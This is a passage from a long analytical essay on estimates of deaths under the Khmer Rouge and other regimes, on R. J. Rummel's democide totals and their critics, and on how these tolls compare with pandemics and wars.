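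Kiernan also points to the regime's own population figures, which fell from 7.7 million in March 1976 to 7.3 million that August. Khmer Rouge statistics often served as propaganda, but the August figure was confidential, and planners had no obvious reason to invent a decline. Both figures are higher than Vickery's for 1975, even though fewer people had died by then.

Vickery estimated only 740,800 excess deaths and attributed 300,000 of them to execution. The writer Bruce Sharp, in *Counting Hell* (2005), objects that Vickery also relied on a high count of survivors from local officials, who had reason to exaggerate, and ignored people who had moved from Vietnam after 1979. Heuveline doubts that the officials inflated their count by much, so Vickery's low figure for the starting population was probably the more serious error.

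The CIA itself estimated that the population fell by 1.2 to 1.8 million. This isn't a death toll, because it includes at least 250,000 people who left for Vietnam, and births offset some of the deaths. The CIA also assumed only 50,000 to 100,000 executions. It supposed that the regime targeted 250,000 soldiers, officials and educated people, that a fifth of them died of hunger, and that the regime executed a quarter to a half of the rest. It left out their families and assumed no executions after January 1977, so it missed the party purges. The CIA called its estimates speculative.

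### Interviews and the Cham

Kiernan's best-known estimate, 1.67 million deaths, comes from about 500 interviews with survivors, which he began in 1979. He estimated a death rate for each social and ethnic group and multiplied it by the group's size in 1975. Sharp reproduces the figures, and the table below combines them into fewer groups.

| Group | People in 1975 | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
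| Khmer "new people" | 2,600,000 | 650,000 | 25% |
| Khmer "base people" | 4,500,000 | 675,000 | 15% |
| Chinese | 430,000 | 215,000 | 50% |
| Cham | 250,000 | 90,000 | 36% |
| Vietnamese who had stayed | 20,000 | 20,000 | 100% |
| Lao, Thai and upland minorities | 90,000 | 21,000 | 23% |
| All | 7,890,000 | 1,671,000 | 21% |

Dividing the population this way keeps the new people, who were easier to find among refugees, from distorting the national total. But Kiernan could not draw a random sample because much of the country was still unsafe, and his interviews were subject to survival bias. The death rate for Khmer base people affects the total most because they were more than half the population. Kiernan's reading of interviews by another researcher, Stephen Heder, also gives about 15% for this group, but Heuveline reports Heder's figure as 25%. At that rate, Kiernan's total would rise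 to 2.1 million.

Estimates of Cham deaths vary even more, again because scholars disagree about the starting population. Vickery thought there were 191,000 Cham in 1975 and that at least 11,000 of them died. The Cham researcher Ysa Osman puts the population at 700,000 and the deaths at 500,000 or more. Vickery's figure for survivors, 180,000, nevertheless falls within Osman's range of 139,000 to 200,000. Kiernan's starting figure of 250,000 is the best supported, because official counts between 1874 and 1955 put the Cham at around 3% of the population, while Osman's figure would require 10%.

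### The mass graves

From 1995 the Documentation Center tried to locate every mass grave from the period. Its teams first looked for the ruins of Khmer Rouge prisons, then asked former prisoners, guards and neighbours where the dead were buried. They recorded each site's location by GPS and estimated the number of bodies from witness accounts, earlier exhumations, skulls in local memorials, or the size and type of the pits. By the end of 1999 they had recorded 20,492 graves and estimated that these held 1,112,829 victims of execution.

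The precise total is misleading because nobody counted most of the bodies. Open Development Mekong's *Khmer rouge* data set lists seven sites with an estimated 30,000 to 70,000 bodies each. Together they would hold 210,000 to 490,000, so a few bad estimates could change the total a lot. The count of burial pits has also changed. The Documentation Center of Cambodia's *Mapping the Killing Fields* gives 19,733 for 1995 to 2007, fewer than in 1999, although the later survey covered more districts.

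The total could be too low because the teams had not reached 20 of the 170 districts by 1999, and they entered zero victims where they could not make a reasonable estimate. At one site, a district chief claimed there were about 121,000 bodies, but the team found about 250 skulls in the memorial and recorded zero victims. The total could also be too high. Near one district office, a hospital where most patients died stood close to two prisons, and nobody can tell without forensic work whether the bodies in the graves came from the hospital or the prisons.

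Etcheson used the graves to argue that the official Cambodian figure of 3.3 million deaths might be nearly right. Some interviews suggested that executions caused only 31% of deaths, in which case 1.1 million executions would imply about 3.6 million deaths in all. Kiernan replies that nobody has shown that everyone in the graves was executed. The 31% figure is also a problem because it comes from studies that found far fewer deaths. If there were more executions than those studies found, executions also made up a larger share of the total.

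The official figure came from a house-to-house survey by the post-1979 government in the early 1980s. The survey could count the same death more than once, because relatives in different households could report the same person and investigators added bodies from exhumed graves to the deaths that families had reported. The Documentation Center had earlier concluded that the true number was closer to two million.

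### Heuveline's reconstructions

*'Between one and three million'* (Heuveline, 1998) introduced a method that avoids the doubtful population counts of the early 1980s by using lists of voters the United Nations registered in 1992. Heuveline projected the population forward from 1962 to get 7.7 million in 1970, and backward from the voter lists to get 6.4 million in 1980. After allowing for normal deaths and emigration, he estimated 2.5 million excess deaths during the decade among people born before 1970.

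To isolate the Khmer Rouge years, he subtracted 300,000 deaths for the civil war and 300,000 for a famine in 1979, then added 300,000 for children born after 1970, which gave 2.2 million. The three adjustments are rough, and other plausible assumptions would put the toll for the decade between 1.2 and 3.4 million.

Heuveline's later study, *The boundaries of genocide* (2015), used the 1998 census and gave a range of values to each of 47 uncertain quantities, such as the number of refugees, wartime deaths and people the censuses had missed. A computer drew values at random from these ranges to produce 100 versions of the 1975 population and 100 of the 1979 population. Pairing each 1975 version with each 1979 version gave 10,000 possible death tolls.

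The middle estimate was 1.90 million excess deaths. 95% of the results fell between 1.20 and 2.76 million, and 69% fell between 1.5 and 2.25 million. About one result in 200 was above three million, and a similar share was below one million. Lost births came to about 358,000.

These percentages depend on Heuveline's judgement about how uncertain each quantity was and on his assumption that the quantities varied independently. His estimate is still the most informative, because the others give a single figure or a narrow range without measuring how far off it might be.

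He separated violent deaths from the rest by the age and sex of the dead. Hunger and disease kill mostly young children and old people, while the executioners killed mainly adult men. He attributed as many deaths to hunger and disease as their usual age pattern allowed and counted the rest as violent. His middle estimate was 1.09 million violent deaths, more than 80% of them male.

That is close to the number from the mass graves, which gives both estimates some support, though each is very uncertain. Heuveline's method may undercount women, since the low end of his range includes only 11,000 violent female deaths. It also counts deaths in combat and from mines as violent, so the number of executions is somewhat lower. In interviews by the demographer Marek Sliwinski around 1990, families attributed 37.5% of their relatives' deaths to execution and 35.4% to famine. Another 12.5% were still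 missing, and Heuveline thinks the regime had probably executed most of those.

### Between a fifth and a quarter of the population

A tribunal that Cambodia and the United Nations set up to try the surviving leaders commissioned its own estimate from the demographers Ewa Tabeau and They Kheam. The Phnom Penh Post's *KRT releases demographic survey results* gives their figures as 1.75 to 2.2 million deaths, including 800,000 to 1.3 million by violence. Tabeau reached the total by comparing figures from twelve sources, including Heuveline's earlier work, according to The Cambodia Daily's *Expert Has New Numbers on Deaths Under KR*. The report is therefore a careful review of existing evidence, and its agreement with Heuveline does not independently confirm his estimate.

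| Estimate | Main method | Excess deaths (millions) | Violent deaths (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickery | Population counts | 0.74 | 0.3 |
| Kiernan | Interviews, population estimates | 1.67–1.87 | – |
| Documentation Center | Mass graves | – | 1.11 |
| Tribunal | Review of earlier estimates | 1.75–2.2 | 0.8–1.3 |
| Heuveline, 2015 | Simulated populations | 1.90 (1.20–2.76) | 1.09 (0.73–1.46) |
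| Cambodian government | House-to-house reports | 3.3 | – |

Most of the better estimates imply that between a fifth and a quarter of the population died. They put the population at about eight million in 1975 and 6.1 to 6.6 million in 1979, a fall of roughly a fifth. Births probably outnumbered normal deaths and departures slightly, so excess deaths were probably a little higher than the fall. Kiernan estimates 21 to 24%. Heuveline's middle estimate is 21% of everyone at risk, including children born under the regime, but his 95% range is 13 to 30%.

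By comparison, the Chinese famine killed about 5% of the population, and Stalin's regime killed less than a tenth of the Soviet people over a much longer period. Some groups under other regimes, including the Jews of Europe and the people of Kazakhstan, suffered as badly or worse, but in Cambodia almost the whole population was in danger at once. Kiernan estimates that about one in seven died even among the Khmer base people, the group the regime favoured.

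### The Vietnamese invasion

The Khmer Rouge were still purging their own ranks when a border conflict with Vietnam removed them from power. Vietnamese troops entered Cambodia in December 1977 and withdrew a few weeks later. They invaded again at the end of 1978 and reached Phnom Penh in January, after the Khmer Rouge had fled to the mountains in the north and north-west. The invasion ended the mass killing by taking the prisons and most of the population out of the regime's control.

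The fall of the Khmer Rouge regime did not end the hunger. Many Cambodians left the fields to go home or search for relatives, there was a drought, and the country had no food stocks. Some researchers estimate that the famine of 1979 killed 500,000 people, but Heuveline assumes about 150,000 in his 2015 study. He leaves these deaths out of the regime's toll because they came after its fall, while Sharp argues that they could be included because Khmer Rouge policies had largely caused the famine. Khmer Rouge forces kept fighting the new government until the beginning of 1999, which is one reason the grave surveyors had not reached parts of the north and north-west by then.

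## World totals: how Rummel reached 262 million and what his critics found

Rummel's figure of 262 million is the best-known estimate of how many people governments killed in the twentieth century. He reached it by adding up published estimates, and he attributed more than half of the deaths to the regimes of Stalin, Hitler, Mao and the Khmer Rouge. About a third of the total comes from two decisions he made around a decade after his main study. Researchers can now check some of the rest against archives and censuses, which show that his figures were roughly right for Cambodia and the Holocaust but several times too high for the Soviet Union.

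### Lows, highs and middle values

Rummel worked from other people's publications, mostly in English. Over eight years he recorded almost 8,200 estimates from more than a thousand sources, covering deaths from war, genocide, mass murder and related violence. He noted the lowest and highest estimate for each episode, then added up the lows and the highs separately, first for each regime and then for the world. He thought it very unlikely that the sum of the lowest estimates would be too high, or the sum of the highest too low, so the true number should lie in between. To find the extremes he deliberately used propaganda, such as communist publications on American atrocities in Vietnam.

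He chose a middle value within each range. In his *Democratic Peace Q&A* (2005), he explains that he usually followed the most scholarly and credible sources, and took an average only for some subtotals he could not judge. For 1900 to 1987, his low estimates add up to 76.5 million deaths, the high ones to 359.3 million and the middle values to 169.2 million. He regarded all such totals as rough, and printed figures as exact as 42,672,000 for Stalin only so that his text would match his tables.

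When a reader accused him of preferring high figures for totalitarian states, Rummel replied that his world total of 169 million is much closer to the low estimate than to the high one. That is true by subtraction, but the estimates differ by multiples, so it makes more sense to compare ratios. His total is 2.2 times the low, and the high is 2.1 times his total, which puts him in the middle. His estimate for communist China, 35 million, is about six times the low of 6 million and a third of the high of 103 million. In any case, an estimate's position in its range shows little about its accuracy when propagandists may have supplied the lowest and highest figures.

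The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which tracks deaths in armed conflicts, also records a low, a best and a high figure for each event, but it handles conflicting sources differently. According to *The underreported death toll of wars* (2024), when trusted sources disagree about a single day's violence, the coders take the lower credible estimate as the best figure. If a reasonable claim comes only from a biased source, they enter zero for the low and best figures and use the claim as the high one. These rules make exaggeration unlikely, but they miss real deaths.

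When several groups have listed victims, statisticians can use the overlap between the lists to estimate how many people nobody listed. *Counting the uncounted* (2026) does this for Guatemala, where the army and its allies did most of the killing between 1978 and 1995. One project listed 20,925 of the dead, a truth commission listed 24,897, and 4,336 people were on both lists. The commission had found about 21% of the people on the other list. If it found the same share of all the victims, about 120,000 people died. Adding a third list brings the estimate to about 127,000, although the three lists together contain only 47,803 people.

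The calculation assumes that the lists are independent. If families who spoke to one group were more likely to speak to another, the true toll is higher than the estimate. Few of Rummel's episodes have such lists, so he could rarely have used this method. Still, the Guatemalan figures are a reason not to treat documented deaths as the whole toll.

### From 169 million to 262 million

Rummel's main study covered deaths only through 1987. To cover the rest of the century he added about 4 million, which brought his rounded total to 174 million. He called the 4 million an educated guess. He no longer had the heart to count each episode, so he worked from an informal list of places such as Rwanda, Bosnia and North Korea. A reader pointed out that at earlier rates of killing, the figure would have been 19 million. Rummel attributed the drop to the spread of democracy.

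He next revised the toll of colonial rule, which he had originally put at 870,000 deaths in all the colonies. Then he read *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998), Adam Hochschild's history of the Congo Free State, which King Leopold II of Belgium ran as his private property from 1885 to 1908. Rummel concluded that Leopold's regime had probably killed 10 million people or more and that the French had copied its system of forced labour in their own Congo. He put the toll for all of colonial Africa and Asia, from 1900 to independence, at around 50 million.

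The evidence for 50 million is weak. Hochschild's 10 million estimates the fall in the Congo's population, so it includes lost births, and nobody had taken a census at the start. Many of the deaths also came before 1900, outside the period Rummel was counting. For the other colonies, the *Q&A* gives an overall figure without counting separate episodes. Rummel had good reason to think 870,000 was far too low, but his new figure could be wrong by tens of millions.

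The Chinese famine was the other large addition. In February 2005 Rummel still classed it as man-made but unintended, though he called the decision "a toss up". He counted a doubtful case only if the evidence would persuade a court beyond reasonable doubt. He believed false harvest reports had misled China's leaders, who changed course once their own investigators reported mass starvation.

In November 2005 he reversed the decision, after reading *Mao: The Unknown Story* by Jung Chang and Jon Halliday and Chang's earlier family memoir, *Wild Swans*. In a statement that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Democide*, a post on an economics blog, he wrote that Mao had known about the famine from the beginning and had not cared. He also replaced his own estimate of 27 million famine deaths with Chang and Halliday's 38 million. *20th Century Democide*, a page on Rummel's website, gives the new sum:

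174 million + 38 million (Chinese famine) + 50 million (colonial rule) = 262 million

The two additions come to 88 million, or 34% of the total. The sum also counts some people twice. Rummel added 50 million for the colonies without subtracting the original 870,000. The overlap for China is probably larger, because the famine's excess deaths include killings and camp deaths that Rummel had counted in his earlier 35 million.

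Mao's conduct meets Rummel's test of recklessness whether or not he knew from the beginning, and many historians of China have criticised how Chang and Halliday used their sources. The figure of 38 million is harder to defend, because the better estimates of famine deaths are close to 30 million, which would reduce the world total to 254 million.

### Where better evidence exists

Rummel attributed 61.9 million deaths to the Soviet Union between 1917 and 1987, 42.7 million of them to Stalin's rule from 1929 to 1953. The archives and censuses support about 12 million deaths under Stalin, including the famines, and the total reaches only 21 million if every high estimate is correct.

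Most of the gap comes from the labour camps. Rummel estimated that about 39 million people died in the camps or on the way to them. But Soviet courts and police boards sentenced only 17 to 18 million people to detention between 1930 and 1956, when the camps were at their largest, and most of them survived. Rummel even left out the prisoners whom camps sent home to die, the one large group that the official figures omit.

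For 1936–38 alone, Rummel's middle estimate is 4.3 million deaths. The police recorded 681,692 executions in 1937–38, and Ellman puts all deaths from repression in those two years at 950,000 to 1.2 million. Adding 1936 barely changes this, so Rummel's figure is about four times too high. He published it in 1990, when the archives were only beginning to open, but he still gave 61.9 million for the whole Soviet period in November 2005, more than a decade after Getty and colleagues published the police figures. He did not lower his world total in response to the archives, although he raised it twice after reading new books.

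Rummel's total for Nazi Germany is 20.9 million, within a range of 15 to 31.6 million. Snyder, Kay and Gerlach all put the toll between 11 and 14 million, so Rummel's low, the sum of the lowest estimates he could find, was not a safe minimum. Part of the difference arises because Rummel counts civilians who died in indiscriminate bombing. That can't explain much of it, since his figure for British victims, most of whom died in air raids, is only 87,600. His figure of 12.25 million victims in the Soviet Union probably explains far more, though the number of Soviet civilian victims is still uncertain enough that his figure is not impossible.

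Rummel's estimates were much better where careful scholars had already counted the dead. He put the number of Jewish victims at 5.3 or 5.4 million, within the usual range of 5.1 to 6 million. For the Khmer Rouge he chose about 2 million, close to Heuveline's later middle estimate of 1.9 million.

His figure for China is weak even without the famine deaths. About 15 million of his original 35 million deaths are in labour camps, for which nobody has reliable records. The other 20 million would have to come mainly from executions and massacres. *Rebellion and Repression in China, 1966–1971* puts the death toll of the Cultural Revolution at 1.1 to 1.6 million. Using that estimate, the Cultural Revolution, land reform and the campaign against counter-revolutionaries together killed 2.8 to 5.6 million people. Adding the 2.5 million people who Dikötter estimates were tortured to death or summarily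 killed during the famine would still leave more than half of the 20 million unexplained.

### Harff, Dulić and the problem of sources

Harff reviewed *Death By Government* in 1996 and complained that Rummel's choices were almost always "skewed in the direction of the highest guesses". Two decades later she was more sympathetic, arguing that researchers who compare some 190 countries cannot be experts on each, and that the experts often overrate their knowledge of their own cases. Colonial governments kept few records of births and deaths, and perpetrators seldom record their crimes in full. She therefore thinks it reasonable to assume a high toll at first. She adds that looking for patterns across countries does not require exact figures.

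Her own work on Cambodia shows how hard it is to choose a source. She first used estimates of 1.9 to 3 million deaths, then lowered hers after finding a CIA study that suggested 1.2 to 1.3 million. But the CIA had missed the party purges, and Heuveline's later work brought the middle estimate back up to 1.9 million, so her cautious correction had made her figure less accurate.

Rummel defended his numbers on similar grounds. He wanted to know which kinds of government kill most, and he said that for this he only needed to sort regimes into those that killed a great many people, those near the average, and those that killed few or none. This is a fair defence of the comparison, because Stalin's regime belongs in the top group whether it killed 12 million people or 43 million. It does not justify the world total, because overcounting one country's deaths by 30 million adds 30 million to the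 sum.

The historian Tomislav Dulić (2004) tested Rummel's method on communist Yugoslavia under Josip Broz Tito in *Tito's Slaughterhouse*, comparing Rummel's figures with demographic research from the former Yugoslavia. He found that Rummel had relied largely on hearsay and on claims by highly biased authors. He concluded that Rummel's middle estimates for Tito's killings were much too high and conflicted with Rummel's own figures for the number of people missing from the population.

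The wartime figures for Yugoslavia also look high. In *Statistics Of Yugoslavia's Democide*, Rummel suggests that Croatia's fascist government may have killed some 655,000 people, most of them Serbs. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum currently estimates that it killed more than 310,000 Serbs.

Dulić also disputes Rummel's assumption that overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel out. An estimate cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit, so overestimates can be further off than underestimates. Suppose a massacre killed 100,000 people and five writers put the toll at 20,000, 60,000, 100,000, 300,000 and 1 million. Two are too low and two too high, yet the average is 296,000. Adding up many such episodes increases the error, because most of the averages are too high. Rummel seldom took simple averages, so this example overstates the effect on his work, but very high estimates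 can also influence a researcher who picks the middle value by judgement.

Rummel objected to Dulić's account of his work and denied that the Yugoslav case had wider implications. In *A Reply to Rummel*, Dulić (2004) answers that he had quoted Rummel or used Rummel's own data, and that Rummel had avoided the central criticism of his choice of sources. Dulić leaves open whether better sources would change the results significantly. They would cut the Soviet total by tens of millions, though the Soviet Union would remain among the worst cases.

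### Mass violence since 1800

A newer data set covers a longer period, starting in 1800. It appears in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a study David Althaus and colleagues posted on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. The study lists 116 events that each killed more than 100,000 people. Together they killed 266 million, and the ten worst killed 181 million, or 68%.

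The resemblance to Rummel's 262 million is a coincidence and does not confirm his figure. Althaus and colleagues also cover the whole of the nineteenth century, the years since 1999, and wars such as the First World War, in which millions of the dead were soldiers.

They classify the killers by type of government and by motive. They call an ideology fanatical if its followers are absolutely certain of it, divide humanity into good and evil camps, and are willing to use any means, including extreme violence. By their count, totalitarian regimes caused 153 million deaths (60%), authoritarian regimes 76 million (30%) and democracies less than 3%. Fanatical actors of all kinds caused 174 million (69%), and about four-fifths of those deaths occurred under totalitarian regimes.

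Althaus and colleagues based these percentages only on events with more than 500,000 deaths, which account for 253 million of the 266 million total. The deaths they attribute to totalitarian regimes are about 58% of the full 266 million, with the smaller events left unclassified.

The coding requires much judgement. Althaus and colleagues say that they are not historians and are unsure about many of their classifications. For example, they split the Second World War into three entries, which affects which events rank among the ten worst. They left out famines they considered accidental because they wanted to study killers' intentions, which they regard as the best guide to future harm.

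They therefore included the Ukrainian famine, because they judged that Stalin deliberately made it worse, but excluded about 30 million deaths in the Great Leap Forward and 25 to 30 million in famines in British India. They were less strict about Leopold's Congo and two civil wars in nineteenth-century China, the Taiping Rebellion and the Dungan Revolt. For these three older cases, they also counted deaths from hunger and disease, because the records rarely separate them from violent deaths.

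The main finding depends little on how famines are counted. Adding the Great Leap Forward would raise the totalitarian share from 60% to 65%, and adding the Indian famines too would lower it to about 59%. The share for democracies is more sensitive, rising from under 3% to roughly 10% if one treats Victorian Britain as a democracy and holds it responsible for the Indian famines.

### A range for the four regimes

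The best-supported estimates for Stalin, Hitler, Mao and the Khmer Rouge total 52 to 73 million deaths. Excluding famine deaths, the range is 18 to 26 million.

| Deaths in millions | Without famine | Central estimate | With famine | Central estimate | Rummel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union under Stalin | 3.3–5.1 | 4.2 | 10.0–15.3 | 12.4 | 42.7 |
| Nazi Germany | 11.0–14.0 | 13.0 | 11.0–14.0 | 13.0 | 20.9 |
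| China under Mao | 2.8–5.6 | 3.6 | 29.8–41.6 | 33.6 | 73.2 |
| Khmer Rouge | 0.7–1.5 | 1.1 | 1.5–2.3 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| All four | 17.8–26.2 | 21.9 | 52.3–73.2 | 60.9 | 138.8 |

The range for the Soviet famine of 1931–34 runs from Davies and Wheatcroft's 5.7 million to Levchuk's 8.7 million, and the range for the Chinese famine runs from Coale's 27 million to Yang Jisheng's 36 million. The upper Soviet figure includes 2.5 million deaths in camps and prisons, half a million more than the central estimate. It leaves out Alexopoulos's six million because the evidence for it is indirect. Using the lowest and highest serious estimates for every kind of death would widen the combined range to 40–88 million, though the ends of that range are unlikely.

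The figures for Nazi Germany are the same in both columns because the regime starved people deliberately, and most of them were prisoners or lived in besieged and occupied cities. For Cambodia, the column without famine includes only violent deaths because hunger there is hard to separate from forced labour. Rummel's figure for China covers the years to 1987 and includes the famine. The other figures for China omit the labour camps, whose toll is unknown.

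Famine accounts for almost two-thirds of the central total, and the Chinese famine alone for about half. Whether to count famine deaths therefore affects the total more than any remaining dispute over executions or camps. Replacing Rummel's figures for the four regimes with the central estimates would lower his world total from 262 million to about 184 million. That total would still include the 50 million deaths he attributed to colonial rule. Historians have checked few of his other figures as closely as those for the Soviet Union.

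## How the tolls compare with pandemics and wars

Stalin, Hitler and Mao each killed more people than most recorded epidemics and wars. The Khmer Rouge killed about as many people in one small country as the 1957 influenza pandemic killed worldwide. But the Second World War killed more people than any one of the four regimes, and on the usual estimates the 1918 influenza and HIV/AIDS each did too. Smallpox probably killed several times as many people in the twentieth century as the four regimes combined.

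The table below uses the best-supported ranges for the regimes, including famine deaths. The last column gives deaths as a share of the approximate world population at the time: 400 million in 1350, 1.8 billion in 1918, 2.3 billion in 1944, 3 billion in 1960, 4.1 billion in 1977, 6.4 billion in 2003 and 7.9 billion in 2021.

| Event | Years | Deaths (millions) | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|
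| Second World War | 1939–45 | 70–85 | 3.0–3.7% |
| 1918 influenza | 1918–20 | 50–100 | 2.8–5.6% |
| HIV/AIDS | 1981–2025 | 33.8–61.1 | 0.5–1.0% |
| Black Death, Europe only | 1346–53 | 33–50 | 8–13% |
| China under Mao | 1949–76 | 29.8–41.6 | 1.0–1.4% |
| COVID-19 | 2020–23 | 22.1–27 | 0.3% |
| First World War | 1914–18 | 15–22 | 0.8–1.2% |
| Nazi Germany | 1933–45 | 11.0–14.0 | 0.5–0.6% |
| Soviet Union under Stalin | 1929–53 | 10.0–15.3 | 0.4–0.7% |
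| Khmer Rouge | 1975–79 | 1.5–2.3 | 0.04–0.06% |

The range for HIV/AIDS comes from the annual *Global HIV statistics* (2026) of UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on the disease. Its central estimate is 44.2 million deaths since the epidemic began, including 570,000 in 2025. This estimate is above the top of the range for Mao, although the two ranges overlap.

Our World in Data's *What were the death tolls from pandemics in history?* (2023) estimates that the Black Death killed about 50 million people in Europe, or 50–60% of the population. Historians reached this figure from parish, tax and court records in a few well-documented regions. Others put the loss nearer 40%, which would mean 33 to 40 million deaths. Plague also killed many people in western Asia and North Africa, but nobody has a comprehensive estimate for those regions.

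The same review gives 50 to 100 million deaths for the 1918 influenza. A 2018 reanalysis by Spreeuwenberg and colleagues estimated only about 17 million. If this estimate is right, Mao's regime killed more people than the pandemic did.

No official body keeps a total for either world war, so the table uses commonly quoted ranges, which include civilians who died of hunger and disease. Superfactful's blog post *Smallpox Killed 300 million People in the Last Century Before Eradication* is one of many places that repeat the range for the Second World War.

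### Most pandemics and the largest ones

*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) lists 72 epidemics and pandemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median toll was 76,000, and nine in ten killed fewer than about 6.5 million. Stalin, Hitler and Mao each killed more than 6.5 million. Only about a third of the epidemics killed more than 200,000 people, so the Khmer Rouge killed more people than at least 65% of them did.

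These comparisons depend on the list's low threshold for inclusion, which means it includes many small outbreaks. Many of the ancient tolls are little better than anecdotes, and the list dates from April 2020, when COVID-19 had only begun to spread.

Killing more people than most pandemics is also a weaker distinction than it sounds, because a few pandemics cause nearly all of the deaths. The average toll in the list is 4.9 million, more than sixty times the median. Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed: extreme events are rare, but common enough to dominate the total. For the largest pandemics, Cirillo and Taleb estimate that the chance of a toll greater than *x* falls in proportion to

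*x*^(−1/ξ), with ξ ≈ 1.62

At the estimated ξ, a pandemic ten times as deadly is about a quarter as likely. Because ξ is above 1, the average toll would be infinite if the world's population didn't limit it. With that limit, the expected toll of a pandemic that kills more than 200,000 people is estimated at 20.1 million, compared with an average of 13.9 million for the recorded ones. The estimate of ξ has a wide margin of error, but a comparison of tyranny with the risk from disease should include rare, very large pandemics as well as the typical one, even before considering engineered diseases.

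Smallpox is the clearest case of a disease that killed more people than any regime. Donald Henderson, who directed the campaign to eradicate it, estimated that it killed 300 million people in the twentieth century, according to Our World in Data's *Smallpox*. The figure is rough because nearly all of the deaths are inferred. Governments reported only 11.6 million cases between 1920 and 1978.

Henderson's estimate seems possible but perhaps high. Another researcher put the number of infections in 1967 at 10 to 15 million, when governments reported 132,000. If all of these had been the severe form of smallpox, which killed about 30% of those infected, 3 to 4.5 million people would have died that year. Henderson's total averages 3.9 million deaths a year until the last natural case in 1977. The true number for 1967 was lower than 3 to 4.5 million because the mild form killed fewer than 1% of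 those infected, but infections were probably more common earlier in the century. Even if Henderson's total is three times too high, smallpox killed about 100 million people, while the central estimates for the four regimes add up to 61 million.

The disease tolls in the table cover very different lengths of time. Smallpox was always present in much of the world, so its total covers most of a century. The 1918 influenza killed most of its victims within months, whereas deaths from HIV/AIDS are spread over more than four decades.

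### Confirmed deaths, excess deaths and population

COVID-19 caused 22.1 million excess deaths from 2020 to 2023, according to the World Health Organization's *World health statistics 2026* (2026). Stalin's toll was lower, at about 12.4 million. Excess deaths are the right measure for this comparison because most of Stalin's toll consists of excess deaths in famines. Governments had reported only 7.0 million COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2023, and using that figure would make the pandemic's toll appear smaller than Stalin's.

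Counts of confirmed COVID-19 deaths omit people who died untested and people who died of other conditions because hospitals could not treat them. In 2020 there was nearly one additional death for every reported one, and by 2023 there were about nine, largely because countries had stopped testing. A similar count for a famine would include only people whose death records named hunger as the cause, and Soviet inspectors removed such entries in Ukraine.

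Excess deaths are estimates too. WHO's *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020 and 2021* (2022) covers only the first two years, so using its figure as the pandemic's toll leaves out about a third of the deaths. For the same two years, The Economist estimated 17.8 million and the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre, estimated 18.2 million. By November 2023, The Economist's estimate had reached 27 million, well above WHO's newer figure but still below the range for Mao.

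Some historical tolls measure population decline rather than deaths. Our World in Data's list of pandemics includes 48 million deaths in the Americas between 1492 and 1600. That figure is the fall in the Native American population, from about 54 million to 5.6 million. It therefore includes missing births, and it reflects conquest and slavery as well as smallpox and measles. Nobody can say with confidence how many people Europeans killed and how many died of disease alone.

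Population size also matters. COVID-19 killed more people than Stalin or Hitler did, but the world had more than three times as many people by then, and each dictator killed a larger share of humanity. In a more extreme example from Cirillo and Taleb, the Antonine plague, which spread through the Roman Empire from 165 to 180, killed about 7.5 million people, fewer than Stalin did. But the world had only 202 million people at the time, and the same share of the 2020 population would have been about 283 million.

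In *20th Century Democide*, Rummel compared democide to "a modern Black Plague". His total at the time, 169 million deaths, is more than three times the number of Europeans who died in the Black Death. But it equals about 7% of the world's population in 1944 and was spread over 88 years, whereas the Black Death killed around half of Europe in about seven years.

### War deaths and state killing

Adding the Nazi toll to the total for the Second World War would count about 13 million people twice. Without them, the war's toll is 57 to 72 million, still several times the regime's. That remainder includes other victims of state killing, among them about 6 million people whose deaths Rummel attributes to Japan.

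Rummel tried to avoid double counting by classifying every wartime death as either democide or a war death. In an essay on the Holocaust, he explains that he counted a killing as democide if the Geneva Conventions and their 1977 protocols would now outlaw it. Under this rule, the Holocaust is democide, while the death of a villager caught in crossfire is a war death. The rule is sensible but hard to apply to people who starved behind the front, because armies may have caused the hunger without intending it.

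Rummel's best-known comparison, made on his website, is that democide killed six times as many people as died in combat in all the century's wars. The comparison is weak because it depends on his democide total, which he revised. In 1994 he put the ratio at almost four, dividing the 151 million victims of the fifteen worst regimes by 38.5 million battle dead. It rose mainly because he later added deaths from the Chinese famine and colonial rule.

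Combat deaths are only part of a war's toll. Rummel, writing in The Wall Street Journal (1986), gave 9 million battle deaths for the First World War and 15 million for the Second, but the Second World War's full toll is about five times his figure. His comparison thus includes villagers who starved under Mao but leaves out most civilians who died of hunger or disease because of a war. His essay on the Holocaust obscures this by calling the same 38.5 million "war-dead", which he defines to include civilians who died in famines and epidemics related to battle, even though the two world wars alone killed far more people than that.

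Other writers have dropped the qualification. History of Information's *"Death by Government" 1900-1987 = 212 Million* states that governments killed over six times as many people as died in the century's wars, and puts the war deaths at 34 million.

A fairer comparison would include civilians in the war deaths as well as in the democide total. The two world wars killed 85 to 107 million people. Subtracting the victims of Nazi Germany and Japan, about 19 million, leaves 66 to 88 million. Rummel's world democide total, corrected to about 184 million, is 2.1 to 2.8 times that. Without his weakly supported 50 million for the colonies, the ratio is 1.5 to 2.0. Including the century's other wars would lower it further. Governments probably did kill more unarmed people than the number who died in war from other causes, but the ratio is closer to two than to six.

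Rummel's battle figures support the more modest claim that these regimes killed more people than most wars. He counts about 14.5 million battle deaths in all wars between 1900 and 1987 combined, excluding the two world wars. Hitler's regime alone killed nearly that many people, and Stalin's killed not many fewer. Including civilian deaths would raise the tolls of those wars considerably, but a typical war's toll would have to rise enormously to match either regime's. The Khmer Rouge's toll, however, is of the same order as that of the Korean War or the Vietnam War.

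### Annual death rates under the four regimes

A total favours large countries and long reigns, so it is a poor measure of how dangerous a regime was to the people under it. The annual death rate from state killing corrects for both:

Annual death rate = deaths ÷ (average population × years in power)

The denominator is person-years, the total number of years that people lived under the regime. Cambodia's population averaged about 7.2 million during the Khmer Rouge's 3.7 years in power, which comes to about 27 million person-years. Dividing 1.9 million deaths by that total gives 71 deaths per 1,000 people a year.

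The calculations use rounded average populations of 170 million over 24 years for Stalin and 700 million over 27 years for Mao.

Person-years under Nazi rule are harder to estimate because the number of people Germany ruled rose and fell with the war. Gerlach puts the non-Jewish foreign population from which the regime drew its victims at 220 million, and his figures imply about 7 million foreign Jews. If these people lived under the control of Germany or its allies for three years on average, they account for 680 million person-years. About 75 million Germans over 12.3 years add 920 million, for a total of 1.6 billion.

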